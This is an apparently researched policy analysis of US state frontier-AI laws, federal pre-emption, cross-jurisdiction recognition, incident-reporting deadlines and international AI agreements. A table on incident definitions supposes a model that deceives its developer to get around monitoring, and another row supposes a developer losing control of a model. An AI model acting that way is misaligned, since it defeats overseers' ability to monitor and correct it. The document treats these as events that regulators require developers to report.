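The total fell by 10%, which rules out a general freeze and doesn't look like a rush either. The fall in the number of states is better evidence that states held back, but as many as four of the ten missing states could be due to the calendar, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. However, public concern about AI was growing, so the total might have risen without the prospect of a federal law.

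If the threat to broadband money worked, states with more of it at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States with no new AI law had an average of $921 million at stake, compared with $742 million for the others. But nearly half of that gap is due to California, which had not yet finished its session. Moving California to the other group changes the averages to about $874 million and $780 million. (Babwah Brennen's article gives these two figures in reverse, but only this order fits the totals.) The remaining difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, because the 50 states are so unequal.

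Party control made little difference to whether a state had enacted an AI law. About 61% of the states under full Republican control had done so, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control, a gap of about two states.

#### The subjects of the laws

A better test is to compare the subjects of state law that the order threatened with those it spared. Other changes in 2026 affected both groups, so if states shifted from the threatened subjects to the spared ones, that would suggest the order influenced their laws.

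The subjects of state AI laws did shift. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, programs designed for friendship or emotional support. By July 2026, 14 more states had done so, eight of them under Republican control. These laws deal partly with risks to children, a subject the order exempts. Only Illinois was about to join California and New York in regulating frontier developers, though Connecticut adopted the whistleblower protection from those two states' laws. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared.

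Some of this would have happened anyway. Babwah Brennen thinks that child safety and data centres would have attracted attention without the order. The number of data centre laws hardly changed, from 27 to 28, even though the order spared them too. The retreat from discrimination laws started before either federal threat.

#### Bills that states narrowed or dropped

The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the executive order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow their legislation. This can't be right for Texas, because the governor signed the narrower act six months before the order. Colorado's retreat also began before the order, though the Justice Department later contributed to it. Virginia's governor vetoed a discrimination bill two months before anyone in Congress proposed the moratorium, so the proposal can't have prompted the veto.

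Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* (May 2025) reported the sponsors' own explanations. Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored the Virginia bill, described a "coordinated effort" to block state legislation. James Maroney of Connecticut had just removed the discrimination rules from his bill, a week after the moratorium appeared. He blamed venture capital's influence on the Trump administration, which he said was "leaking down to the state level". A change in federal attitudes may therefore have influenced the states before there was any legal threat. But business groups and governors were also pressing for narrower bills, and sponsors whose bills have failed have reason to blame outsiders.

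The strongest evidence that states are holding back comes from Utah and Florida. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) quotes the privacy lawyer David Stauss as saying that the administration had "played a role in killing bills" in both. Republicans run both states, so the president could pressure allies there without a lawsuit. Stauss wondered whether the administration would have the same power in 2027.

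New York's governor was evidently less worried, since she signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 a month after the June draft proposed to displace it. Neither date is evidence that the states hurried, because the New York legislature had set its timetable months earlier and the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 before the draft came out.

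No state sponsor in these accounts describes speeding up a bill to beat Congress. The closest evidence is a remark by Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who told Pluribus that Congress would not have proposed a moratorium if the states' movement had "petered out". Trahan now writes that state lawmakers are asking "how far they can go, not whether to go at all", but she is writing after the election, as a politician making her party's case. Overall, the federal threat seems to have stopped some bills in states allied with the president and moved others towards safer subjects, but the evidence that it sped up bills is much weaker.

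### When states compete to write the national rule

States have a further reason to act if they think Congress will adopt one of their laws instead of just cancelling them. Callander and Harstad, whose work on free-riding also explains why governments wait, modelled this case in the version they published in 2015. Two states have different ideal policies, shown as points on a line a distance *h* apart. They then go through three steps:

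1. Each state chooses where on the line to put its policy.
2. Each decides whether to experiment, where *k* is again the cost and *p* the chance of success.
3. Both see the results and end up with a final policy. The further this is from a state's ideal, the more it costs that state.

If there is no national government, each state chooses in step 3 whether to keep its own policy or copy the other's. If there is one, a national median voter picks one of the two policies and both states must use it. A policy that succeeded beats one that failed. If both succeeded or both failed, the policy closer to the median voter wins. Neither state knows beforehand exactly where that voter will be. The chance that state A wins such a tie is

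½ + *σ*(*x*A + *x*B)/2

where *x*A and *x*B are the positions of the two policies, with the centre at zero and A on the negative side. The number *σ* is higher when the voter's position is more predictable.

Suppose the voter could be anywhere between −1 and 1, which makes *σ* equal to ½. With policies at −0.5 and 0.5, each state has a 50% chance of winning a tie. If A moves its policy to −0.3, its chance rises to 55%. B can respond by moving inwards too. Neither state wants to live under the other's policy, so the prospect of a national rule can make their policies converge, although the same states would have reason to diverge without that prospect. Callander and Harstad call this competition a policy tournament.

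In an interview with Andrews (2015), Callander gave the example of Massachusetts, whose health insurance reforms became a basis for the national Affordable Care Act of 2010.

The model predicts convergence only under certain conditions. If a state moves too close to its rival, the rival will hardly mind losing and may skip its own experiment. The first state would then lack a possible replacement if its own policy failed. In the paper's numerical example, where *p* is 1/3, *k* is 1/4 and the loss from distance is the distance squared, the states move towards each other only if their ideals are more than 0.41 apart. Between about 0.18 and 0.41, they move further apart to keep each other experimenting.

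More states make a tournament less useful. With *n* states, it can do better than leaving states alone only if *p*, each experiment's chance of success, is below 1/*n*. That limit is 1 in 50 if all 50 states compete, and 1 in 3 if only three seriously compete.

The model also assumes that the national rule comes from a state. Under a moratorium no state's policy becomes that rule, so states have no reason to compete. This helps to reconcile the two predictions about how states respond to the threat of pre-emption. The prospect of a moratorium should make them hold back, while the prospect of a national law based on theirs should make them legislate. Congress was considering a moratorium in 2025, and since June 2026 it has been considering something closer to a national law based on state laws.

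### Did Congress take the states' template?

The June draft repeats provisions that the three state laws share and, where the laws differ, adopts one of their versions.

| Provision | Federal draft | Closest state law |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | All three |
| Heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | All three |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | All three, though they require a single incident |
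| Lighter duties | Revenue above $50 million | None; the states set no minimum |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California |
| What counts as an incident | No actual harm needed | None |
| Audits | Every six months, by auditors with a federal licence | Illinois, which requires yearly audits and no licence |
| Ownership statements | None | New York and Illinois require them |

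The wording confirms the borrowing, because two drafters would be unlikely to arrive at the same list of crimes separately. Like California's SB 53, the draft counts a model's unsupervised conduct as catastrophic if a person who did the same would be guilty of murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including such theft by false pretense". FPF also finds that the draft's framework and transparency report requirements closely follow those in the state laws.

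This supports the part of the model in which a national government adopts state policy. It is much weaker evidence that the states converged because they expected Congress to adopt their policy. New York took California's text in December 2025, when the federal proposals under discussion were meant to remove state rules. Companies wanted one set of rules, and copying a finished law was easy. Those two facts would have produced the same convergence even if no one had expected Congress to act.

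The details don't fit the tournament model very well either. Where California and New York differed, Illinois mostly took the stricter rule, and it then added audits. A state trying to please a national median voter would more likely have moved towards the middle. Congress combined pieces of several laws instead of choosing a winner, and it did so before it had any results. When the draft appeared, SB 53 had been in effect for five months, and New York's and Illinois's laws had not started. In the model a policy wins by working, but Congress had evidence only that these provisions could pass a legislature.

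The chance to influence federal law may become a clearer motive for state legislators. They have seen a federal draft take up an audit requirement that Illinois had only just passed. Omer Tene, a lawyer quoted by Bracy, expects the new Congress to draw on California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's AI Act, has just won a seat in the House. If state sponsors start saying they are writing for Congress, or if a state softens a bill to make it easier to adopt nationally, that would be much better evidence for the model than similar wording is.

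### One rulebook or state experiments?

The case for a national rulebook is strong for frontier models because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If two states required incompatible changes to training, the developer would have to satisfy the stricter state everywhere, and that state would in effect set policy for the others. Supporters also argue that the federal government has better access to expertise. Trahan's office says the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, up from $15 million. In a statement published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state" patchwork.

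The best reply to the patchwork argument is that frontier developers don't face a patchwork. Only three states have laws, and these largely agree on who is covered and what they must do. A company that meets the strictest version of each rule can comply with all three. A federal floor would bring the remaining states up to a common minimum without cancelling any state law. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft instead turns the states' floor "into a federal ceiling". His group's other claims are less convincing. MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, warns that the draft endangers laws that protect children online, but the draft preserves laws on how companies offer AI products. It is less clear, as FPF explains, whether the draft would preserve a child safety law that requires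 a developer to change how it trains or tests a model before release.

A federal minimum has its own weakness, because someone must decide whether the state or federal rule is stronger. The federal draft covers incidents that have harmed nobody, which state laws mostly don't, but it gives developers longer to report incidents than New York does. Comparing whole laws would be difficult, so Congress would need to say for each duty whether states may exceed the minimum.

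The case for state experiments goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. States have acted faster than Congress. As of its August update, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, included only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. State laws have also provided some evidence. Opponents predicted that rules would make America lose its lead over China, and Trahan replies that California remains home to many of the top AI companies after almost a year of SB 53. That is a fair answer to the prediction that companies would leave at once, but it doesn't show that the law has made anyone safer.

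The main reply to Brandeis, made by Wiseman and Owen in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, is that states experiment less than his theory supposes because they avoid risk and free-ride on each other. Laws on frontier models are also hard to evaluate. A state rule that changes a model changes it for users everywhere, so there is no untreated group to compare with. The catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent are rare enough that a state could go decades without one whether or not its law worked. The more closely states copy each other, the less anyone can learn by comparing them, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois are nearly the same, with the audits in Illinois as the main difference.

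The draft's three-year limit is a compromise between these positions. Trahan's office says the limit would force Congress to stay engaged as the technology changes. But the draft's audit requirement would expire on the same day as its bar on state laws. If Congress renewed neither, the federal audits would end just as the states regained the power to require their own, and Illinois would have had no way to find out during those three years whether its audits worked.

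## Recognition: when complying with one law counts under another

If Congress sets national minimum standards but leaves state laws in place, frontier developers will have to obey both. They already face overlapping rules in California and the EU, and New York and Illinois will add theirs in January 2027. The amount of extra work depends on how compatible the laws are.

Two laws may contain identical rules, such as the definition of catastrophic risk that California, New York and Illinois share. They may also contain different rules that a company can meet with the same conduct. For example, a company that reports an incident to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Finally, a jurisdiction may adopt *recognition*, a rule that counts compliance with another jurisdiction's law as compliance with its own.

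A company can comply with several laws at once without any agreement between governments, by meeting the shortest deadline and including in its documents everything that any of the laws requires. This fails only if one law forbids what another requires. Recognition matters when a company wants to do less than the laws together require, for example by reporting an incident to one government instead of four.

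### One safety framework for several laws

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both call for a *safety framework*, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The comparison below uses Kyrychenko and colleagues' summary of the Code and the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
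|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Usually those above 10^25 operations | Those above 10^26 operations |
| Levels of risk | Set tiers and say which risks are acceptable | Describe the thresholds used, which may have several tiers |
| Release | Hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable | Describe how the company reviews risks before release |
| Outside evaluators | Give independent evaluators free access | Describe how the company uses third parties |
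| Review | Every 12 months, or sooner if necessary | At least once a year |
| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office, without redactions | The public, with redactions |

A framework written for the Code will cover much of SB 53, because the Code requires companies to do several things that SB 53 only requires them to describe. A company still has to check the framework against SB 53's list of ten topics, which includes the security of unreleased weights and risks from using a model internally. The company can then publish a redacted version and send the full text to EU regulators.

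SB 53 also requires developers to explain how their framework incorporates international standards. A developer could do this by describing what it does under the EU Code. European rules would then shape a California document, even though California has never accepted them as a substitute for its own.

New York and Illinois require frameworks on the same ten topics. Illinois doesn't require its framework until January 2028, but the delay will make little difference. Illinois's thresholds match California's, so most of the large developers it covers will have been publishing frameworks since 2026. Morrison Foerster therefore advises these developers to start from the material they prepared for California or New York.

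The reports that developers publish with each new model are even easier to combine. All three states let a company include the required information in a *system card*, the document many developers already publish at release. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so a card prepared for Illinois would work in the other two states too.

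Companies don't always put all their commitments in one framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises in a separate document, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own compliance framework.

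#### How much the frameworks promise

A framework can satisfy several laws and still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall, so known methods could make up much of the shortfall.

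Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The EU Code has a similar requirement, that companies set criteria for acceptable risk. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise.

These scores don't measure legal compliance. The criteria describe an ideal more demanding than either law, and they assess what companies wrote rather than what they did. The evaluation also came out just before SB 53 took effect, so later frameworks may be better. Stelling and colleagues also consider it legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

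Relying on one document also spreads any weakness in it. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors' models. If one company loosened its framework and others followed, the promises that California, New York and Illinois can enforce would all weaken without any legislature changing its law. The EU should be less exposed, because the Code sets some requirements of its own for companies.

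### An incident on 1 March 2027

Suppose a developer that meets every threshold and has signed the EU Code discovers a serious incident at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. The state deadlines below come from SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Deadline |
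|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |
| New York | It determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts to support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 9:00, Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois | It has facts to support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 9:00, Thursday 4 March |
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | It discovers that risk | 24 hours | 9:00, Tuesday 2 March |
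| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | It becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days | Wednesday 3 March |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | As above | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
| EU Code, death | As above | 10 days | Thursday 11 March |
| EU Code, other serious harm | As above | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

Which jurisdiction has the strictest deadline depends on what happened. New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines than the EU for a death, but the EU has the shortest ordinary deadline if a model helps to shut down a power grid. A developer that reports to all four regulators by 9:00 on Wednesday will meet every deadline except the 24-hour one.

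The 24-hour rule for imminent danger requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority may not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports, so a careful developer would contact both. The EU Code has no separate deadline for imminent danger.

#### What an early report leaves unsettled

Reporting early doesn't help a developer decide whether it has to report at all, because the EU and the states define incidents differently.

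| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and nobody is hurt | Report, unless it happened in a test designed to elicit this | Probably no report, unless there was also a security breach |
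| A model's bad medical advice leads to one death | Usually no report | Report |
| A developer loses control of a model, which seriously injures someone | Report | Report |

Neither side's definition is stricter overall, so a company that wanted a single procedure would have to look for every event on either list. The compute thresholds also differ, so an incident involving a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could fall under the EU's rules but not the states'.

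The deadlines also run from different starting points. Suppose engineers have good reason on Monday 1 March to believe that an incident has occurred but confirm it only at 9:00 on Friday 5 March. Their Illinois deadline will already have passed on Thursday. If California counts the confirmation as the discovery, the developer has until 20 March. New York's wording is less clear, because the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief. Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, mentions only the determination, which would move the deadline to Monday 8 March. Relying on that reading would be risky, because the act also includes reasonable belief.

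The developer also has to file with a separate office in each state, and in Illinois with both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The states require little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The EU Code requires a fuller account, including the causes and the company's response, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The states allow a developer to amend its report but don't require it to.

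Regulators could reduce this duplication by sharing reports. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities" and can consider the need to coordinate. California's law names only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as recipients. Sharing doesn't excuse the developer from filing its own report.

### Will companies follow the strictest rule everywhere?

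Companies may handle differing rules by following the strictest one in every market, as the theory of the Brussels effect predicts for products that they can't easily vary between markets. Staff also find one procedure simpler to follow than four. Cooley thinks a harmonised approach to the California and New York laws is feasible, and Morrison Foerster advises developers to build a reporting process that can meet both the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

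The same reasoning applies to dates. If a company has to change how it tests models for the EU in 2025, it gains little from a later start date in Illinois. Large companies can therefore end up following similar practices in jurisdictions whose laws take effect at different times, because the first demanding rule to apply affects the product they sell everywhere.

The argument applies less well to paperwork, because a company can easily file different paperwork in each market. Sending New York's report to California twelve days before California's deadline takes almost no staff time, but it puts an admission on record before the company has finished investigating. Its lawyers may prefer to use all the time California allows.

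Companies can also delay a product in stricter markets until it meets any conditions that apply there, while releasing it elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU and Britain the following February.

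These delays are weak evidence about laws on frontier models. Both came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and Sora was also late in Britain, which had no AI law. Data protection and other online rules are more likely causes.

A company may also offer a regional version, with the same underlying model but different features, filters or privacy settings. Avoiding a single American state's law this way is harder. The RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in New York, so a developer would have to keep the model out of the state to avoid the law.

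### What developers asked for and what states enacted

Some developers have asked governments to formally recognize compliance with other rules, instead of combining the rules themselves. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. He asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which OpenAI had already signed.

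Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 in September. It said it would prefer a federal standard but didn't think California should wait for one. Developers preferred a single set of rules but differed on what California should do in the meantime.

The version of SB 53 that Newsom signed has a much narrower clause than OpenAI had requested. California may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only for incident reporting. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and signing the EU Code doesn't count. OpenAI nevertheless welcomed the law as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government. Its letter may have encouraged legislators to include the clause, but the order of events alone isn't enough to establish that.

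New York copied the clause with one useful change, and Illinois extended it to its entire act. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have gone much further.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Federal rules | Federal rules | Federal rules | EU Code, federal testing agreements or another state's similar framework |
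| In place of | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act | The bill's protocol and reporting conditions |
| Main condition | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting | As California | As California, plus equivalent risk rules and independent audits | A similar safety protocol, or compliance with the other state's framework |
| State gets a copy of incident reports | Not required | Required | Not required | No incident reports |

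The three enacted clauses share a safeguard. A developer must declare that it intends to rely on the federal rule, and if it then breaks that rule, it has also broken state law. This applies even to federal guidance, which companies can normally ignore without penalty, so a state could enforce that guidance against any developer that had chosen to rely on it.

None of these states accepts compliance with another state's law. A developer that reports an incident to California must still report it to New York, although the two acts define incidents in the same words. There is little federal law for the clauses to recognise at present because the United States has no general AI statute. Illinois has told its agency that it "shall designate" at least one federal rule that meets all the conditions, without saying what to do if there isn't one.

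The separate Illinois bill offered almost exactly the two options that OpenAI had requested from California, though the resemblance doesn't show who wrote the bill. Besides relief from paperwork, it would have given developers that met its conditions immunity from liability for critical harms, including the deaths of 100 or more people, unless they had caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

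The June 2026 federal draft would override state laws on model development, so developers would need recognition only for state duties that apply after deployment.

### Could recognition let companies choose the weakest regulator?

The main objection to recognition is that companies will choose the least demanding of the accepted laws. Without recognition, a company that operates everywhere has to meet the strictest rule. If New York unconditionally let developers satisfy its reporting rule by complying with California's, every developer covered by both laws could take 15 days to report, and New York's 72-hour deadline would no longer bind them.

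A weak regulator could cause the same problem even if the laws were identical. One government might investigate every late report while another investigated none. A company would have good reason to choose the second, and some governments might neglect enforcement to attract companies.

Supporters can reply that a government decides what to recognise and can set conditions. The enacted clauses set reasonably good ones. A federal reporting rule must be equivalent or stricter, and California and New York must withdraw their approval if it stops qualifying. Each state can still punish violations itself. New York also requires developers to send it a copy of each federal report at the same time as they send it to federal officials, so its regulator can check what they have disclosed. California has no such requirement and could end up enforcing a rule without seeing the reports.

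The separate Illinois bill shows how much the conditions matter. For the EU option, a developer with a similar protocol only had to agree to be bound by the Code's safety requirements, and the bill didn't require the developer to follow them. It also didn't name an official to decide whether another state's framework was similar enough. A company could have claimed the bill's protection just by signing the Code, and Illinois would have depended on the European Commission to notice if the company didn't comply.

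Strict conditions also leave companies with less to gain from recognition. If another government's rule must be at least as demanding on every point, recognition saves a company some duplicate filing but doesn't relax what it has to do. That is sensible if the aim is to cut paperwork, but it will disappoint companies that wanted lighter duties.

The June federal draft, which sets a 15-day reporting deadline and requires audits every six months, is a good test of these clauses. If Congress enacted those rules and left the state reporting laws in place, California could probably accept the federal report instead of its own, but New York probably couldn't, because its deadline is 72 hours. The federal law would include the audits Illinois wants, but its deadline would be too long there as well. Developers would save one filing in California and would still have to report to the other two states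 within 72 hours.

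## International agreement among governments on different calendars

A government can decide alone to recognise another's rules, but governments have to negotiate to agree on a common rule, such as a single deadline for reporting incidents. Those that negotiate over frontier models in 2027 will have laws at very different stages.

### How the stage of a law affects bargaining

If the EU, Britain and the US federal government negotiate a common reporting deadline, the EU will want it to match the deadlines of two to fifteen days already in its Code of Practice, because any other rule would mean reopening the Code and making companies change procedures they have just built. Britain has only a clause in its cyber security bill, with regulations to follow. It can easily put almost any deadline in those regulations, so it can concede this point in return for something it wants more. The US government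 has no frontier AI law. Its negotiators can promise to ask Congress for one, or offer whatever the president can order without Congress.

In general, a government with a law in force defends its text, one with a draft can trade parts of it, and one with neither can offer only promises. But a government with neither may still bargain well if its legislature refuses to act, because that refusal can restrict its negotiator as firmly as a finished law can. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot concede a point may do better than one who can.

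A government that has already passed its own law also loses less if talks fail or produce a weak treaty. The EU can hold out for a strong treaty or accept a weak one, because the AI Act's stricter rules will apply in Europe either way.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU but including all 27 EU members. Its Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject, and its members negotiated it while the EU was writing the AI Act.

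| Date | EU AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| April 2022 | | Negotiating committee first meets |
| September 2022 | | Commission asks for more time |
| November 2022 | | EU members authorise the Commission to negotiate |
| December 2022 | Council settles its position | |
| February 2023 | | Talks resume |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | |
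| March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act | Negotiators finish the text |
| May 2024 | Council approves the Act on 21 May | Ministers adopt the convention on 17 May |

#### The start

There is strong evidence that the EU's timetable delayed the talks. According to Global Partners Digital (2022), a human rights group that followed the negotiations, the Commission unexpectedly told the committee's second meeting that it needed time to align the treaty with the AI Act. EU members then couldn't negotiate individually until the Commission had a mandate, and the committee moved its November meeting to 2023. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found from interviews about the negotiations that Commission officials slowed them on purpose.

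Only the EU can conclude a treaty that may affect its common rules. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) applied this principle to rules in the "foreseeable future" as well as existing ones, and cited the overlap with the AI Act proposal. As a result, 27 of the 46 Council of Europe members could not negotiate for themselves, even though the AI Act had not yet been passed.

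A coalition of campaigners that included the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected to the delay, writing that "there is no pause button for the deployment of AI systems." The immediate delay was two or three months, since talks resumed on 1 February 2023, according to the European Commission's *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed* (2023).

It is less clear that the Act also delayed the end of the negotiations. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, had reported a target of November 2023 for the text, and negotiators missed it by four months. They finished the same month Parliament approved the Act, which may mean that the EU was waiting for its own law. But they were also deadlocked over how to treat private companies, and that alone could have caused the delay.

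#### The scope

The committee's first full text, the zero draft, covered national security. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but didn't mention national security. Member states were still arguing about this when they had to write the Commission's instructions for negotiating the treaty.

The Council's October 2022 paper set out two options. Under Option A, national security was each country's own responsibility, and the treaty did not need to have the same scope as the Act. Under Option B, the treaty had to have the same scope as the Act and would therefore leave out national security. Hoxtell reports that the Commission never received a mandate to include national security, and that the Commission's position became clear once member states had settled the question for the Act. The final treaty exempts national security. American negotiators had wanted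 to include it, partly because governments that abuse human rights would then have had to accept limits on their security services in order to join.

The AI Act may have influenced the national security exemption less than the order of events suggests. Member states wanted national security out of both texts, and the EU's founding treaties already reserve it to them, so they would probably have demanded the exemption even without the AI Act.

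The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, as the AI Act does, but did not get this. The United States would accept duties only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported this position. In the final text, each country decides whether and how to apply the treaty's duties to other companies, and must declare its choice when it ratifies.

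This result doesn't fit the simple rule that the side with a law, or nearly one, defends its text. Hoxtell explains that EU officials knew compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the convention, so Europeans would lose little from a weaker treaty, which might attract more countries. The Americans had no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order mostly bound federal agencies, so US negotiators could credibly insist that they had no authority to offer more, as Schelling would have predicted.

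But a government without an AI law can also fail to ratify an agreement it has signed. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The EU gave up default coverage of companies partly to win that signature, and the convention may never bind the United States.

#### The wording

Hoxtell credits the Commission with bringing several of the AI Act's concepts into the treaty, including duties proportionate to risk, notices to people dealing with an AI system, and regulatory sandboxes. The EU also sought consistent terminology, according to the EEAS's *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*.

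Some of the borrowing from the AI Act happened before the Commission had a mandate to negotiate the treaty. The 2022 zero draft already had special measures for AI systems posing "unacceptable" and "significant" risks. The AI Act proposal had been public for over a year by then, so the drafters could have read it. The treaty's definition of an AI system is poor evidence of EU influence, because it follows the OECD definition that the EU also uses.

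The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). Nobody had ratified it by March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU isn't a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three required from members.

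### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would use its year chairing the G20 to seek common principles and standards for AI, according to the Danish news report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. In November, Burnham set out four areas for a proposed agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he hopes G20 leaders will agree to at their November 2027 summit.

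Burnham presented the four areas as the start of a conversation, and some of them are already law in several places.

| Area | Law that will apply by November 2027 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | EU developers' duties, which cover loss of control; safety frameworks in California and New York | A specific duty to be able to intervene |
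| Transparency: developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Reporting duties in the EU, California, New York and Illinois | A shared definition of an incident and a shared deadline |
| Independent checks on how developers manage risk | Outside evaluation under the EU's voluntary Code | Compulsory audits, which begin in Illinois in January 2028 |
| AI for good, kept away from bad actors | EU bans on some uses, such as making sexual images of people without consent | Any common rule on who may use a dangerous model |

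By the summit, the European Commission will have been able to enforce its frontier duties for fifteen months, and California's law will have applied for almost two years. An agreement on transparency would therefore come too late to shape the first rules. It could still align their definitions and deadlines, but legislators would then have to amend laws that companies already follow. Governments have more freedom on independent checks, because so few have legislated on them. In his evidence to MPs, published by Byrne, Burnham suggested that independent experts might even work inside developers' laboratories, which no current law requires.

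Britain, the host, has no frontier AI law because it decided to seek international principles first. That could make it a more acceptable chair, since it has no law of its own to defend, and Burnham told MPs that Britain had no unique approach for everyone to adopt. But other governments may hesitate to accept duties that Britain hasn't imposed on its own market.

American participation is harder still, because the federal government will negotiate but the frontier laws are state laws. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate could override California's law, but a political declaration could not. If Congress passes a frontier law before November, American negotiators will have a federal law to defend, and it will probably resemble the states' laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the EU would recognise such a law, which would make agreement easier. Chatham House's *How the UK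 should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British plan needs both the United States and China.

#### The September statement on sovereignty

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, with the United States as chair. In their statement of 2 September 2026, they called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. They also promised "sovereign policy frameworks" and described consumers as the people who will determine which AI models best meet their needs.

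An accompanying text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), favours applying existing sector rules and adding new ones only where there are gaps. It asks governments to consider what they lose when people adopt a technology late. International cooperation is to be voluntary. Neither document mentions loss of control or the reporting of AI incidents.

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that all 20 G20 members had agreed to principles on emerging technologies, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). They included Britain, China and the EU, which already had binding AI rules of its own. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) called the agreement a diplomatic win for the Trump administration. Signing did not require the EU to change its rules, because the principles apply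 flexibly and within each member's legal framework.

Burnham's plan doesn't directly contradict the September texts. They allow new rules for problems that existing law can't handle, and a developer's loss of control over a model could well be one. They also support international standards based on performance. A voluntary compact would fit easily with the texts, but one that obliged every member to require independent testing would not, unless some governments had changed their minds since September.

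A voluntary text would resemble the G20's AI principles, which follow the OECD's. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the G20 principles create no direct legal obligation. A voluntary text could still influence the wording of later laws, as the OECD's definition has done. But it would do little to reassure a government that fears acting alone, because other governments could sign and then delay.

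### What the United States and China wrote down

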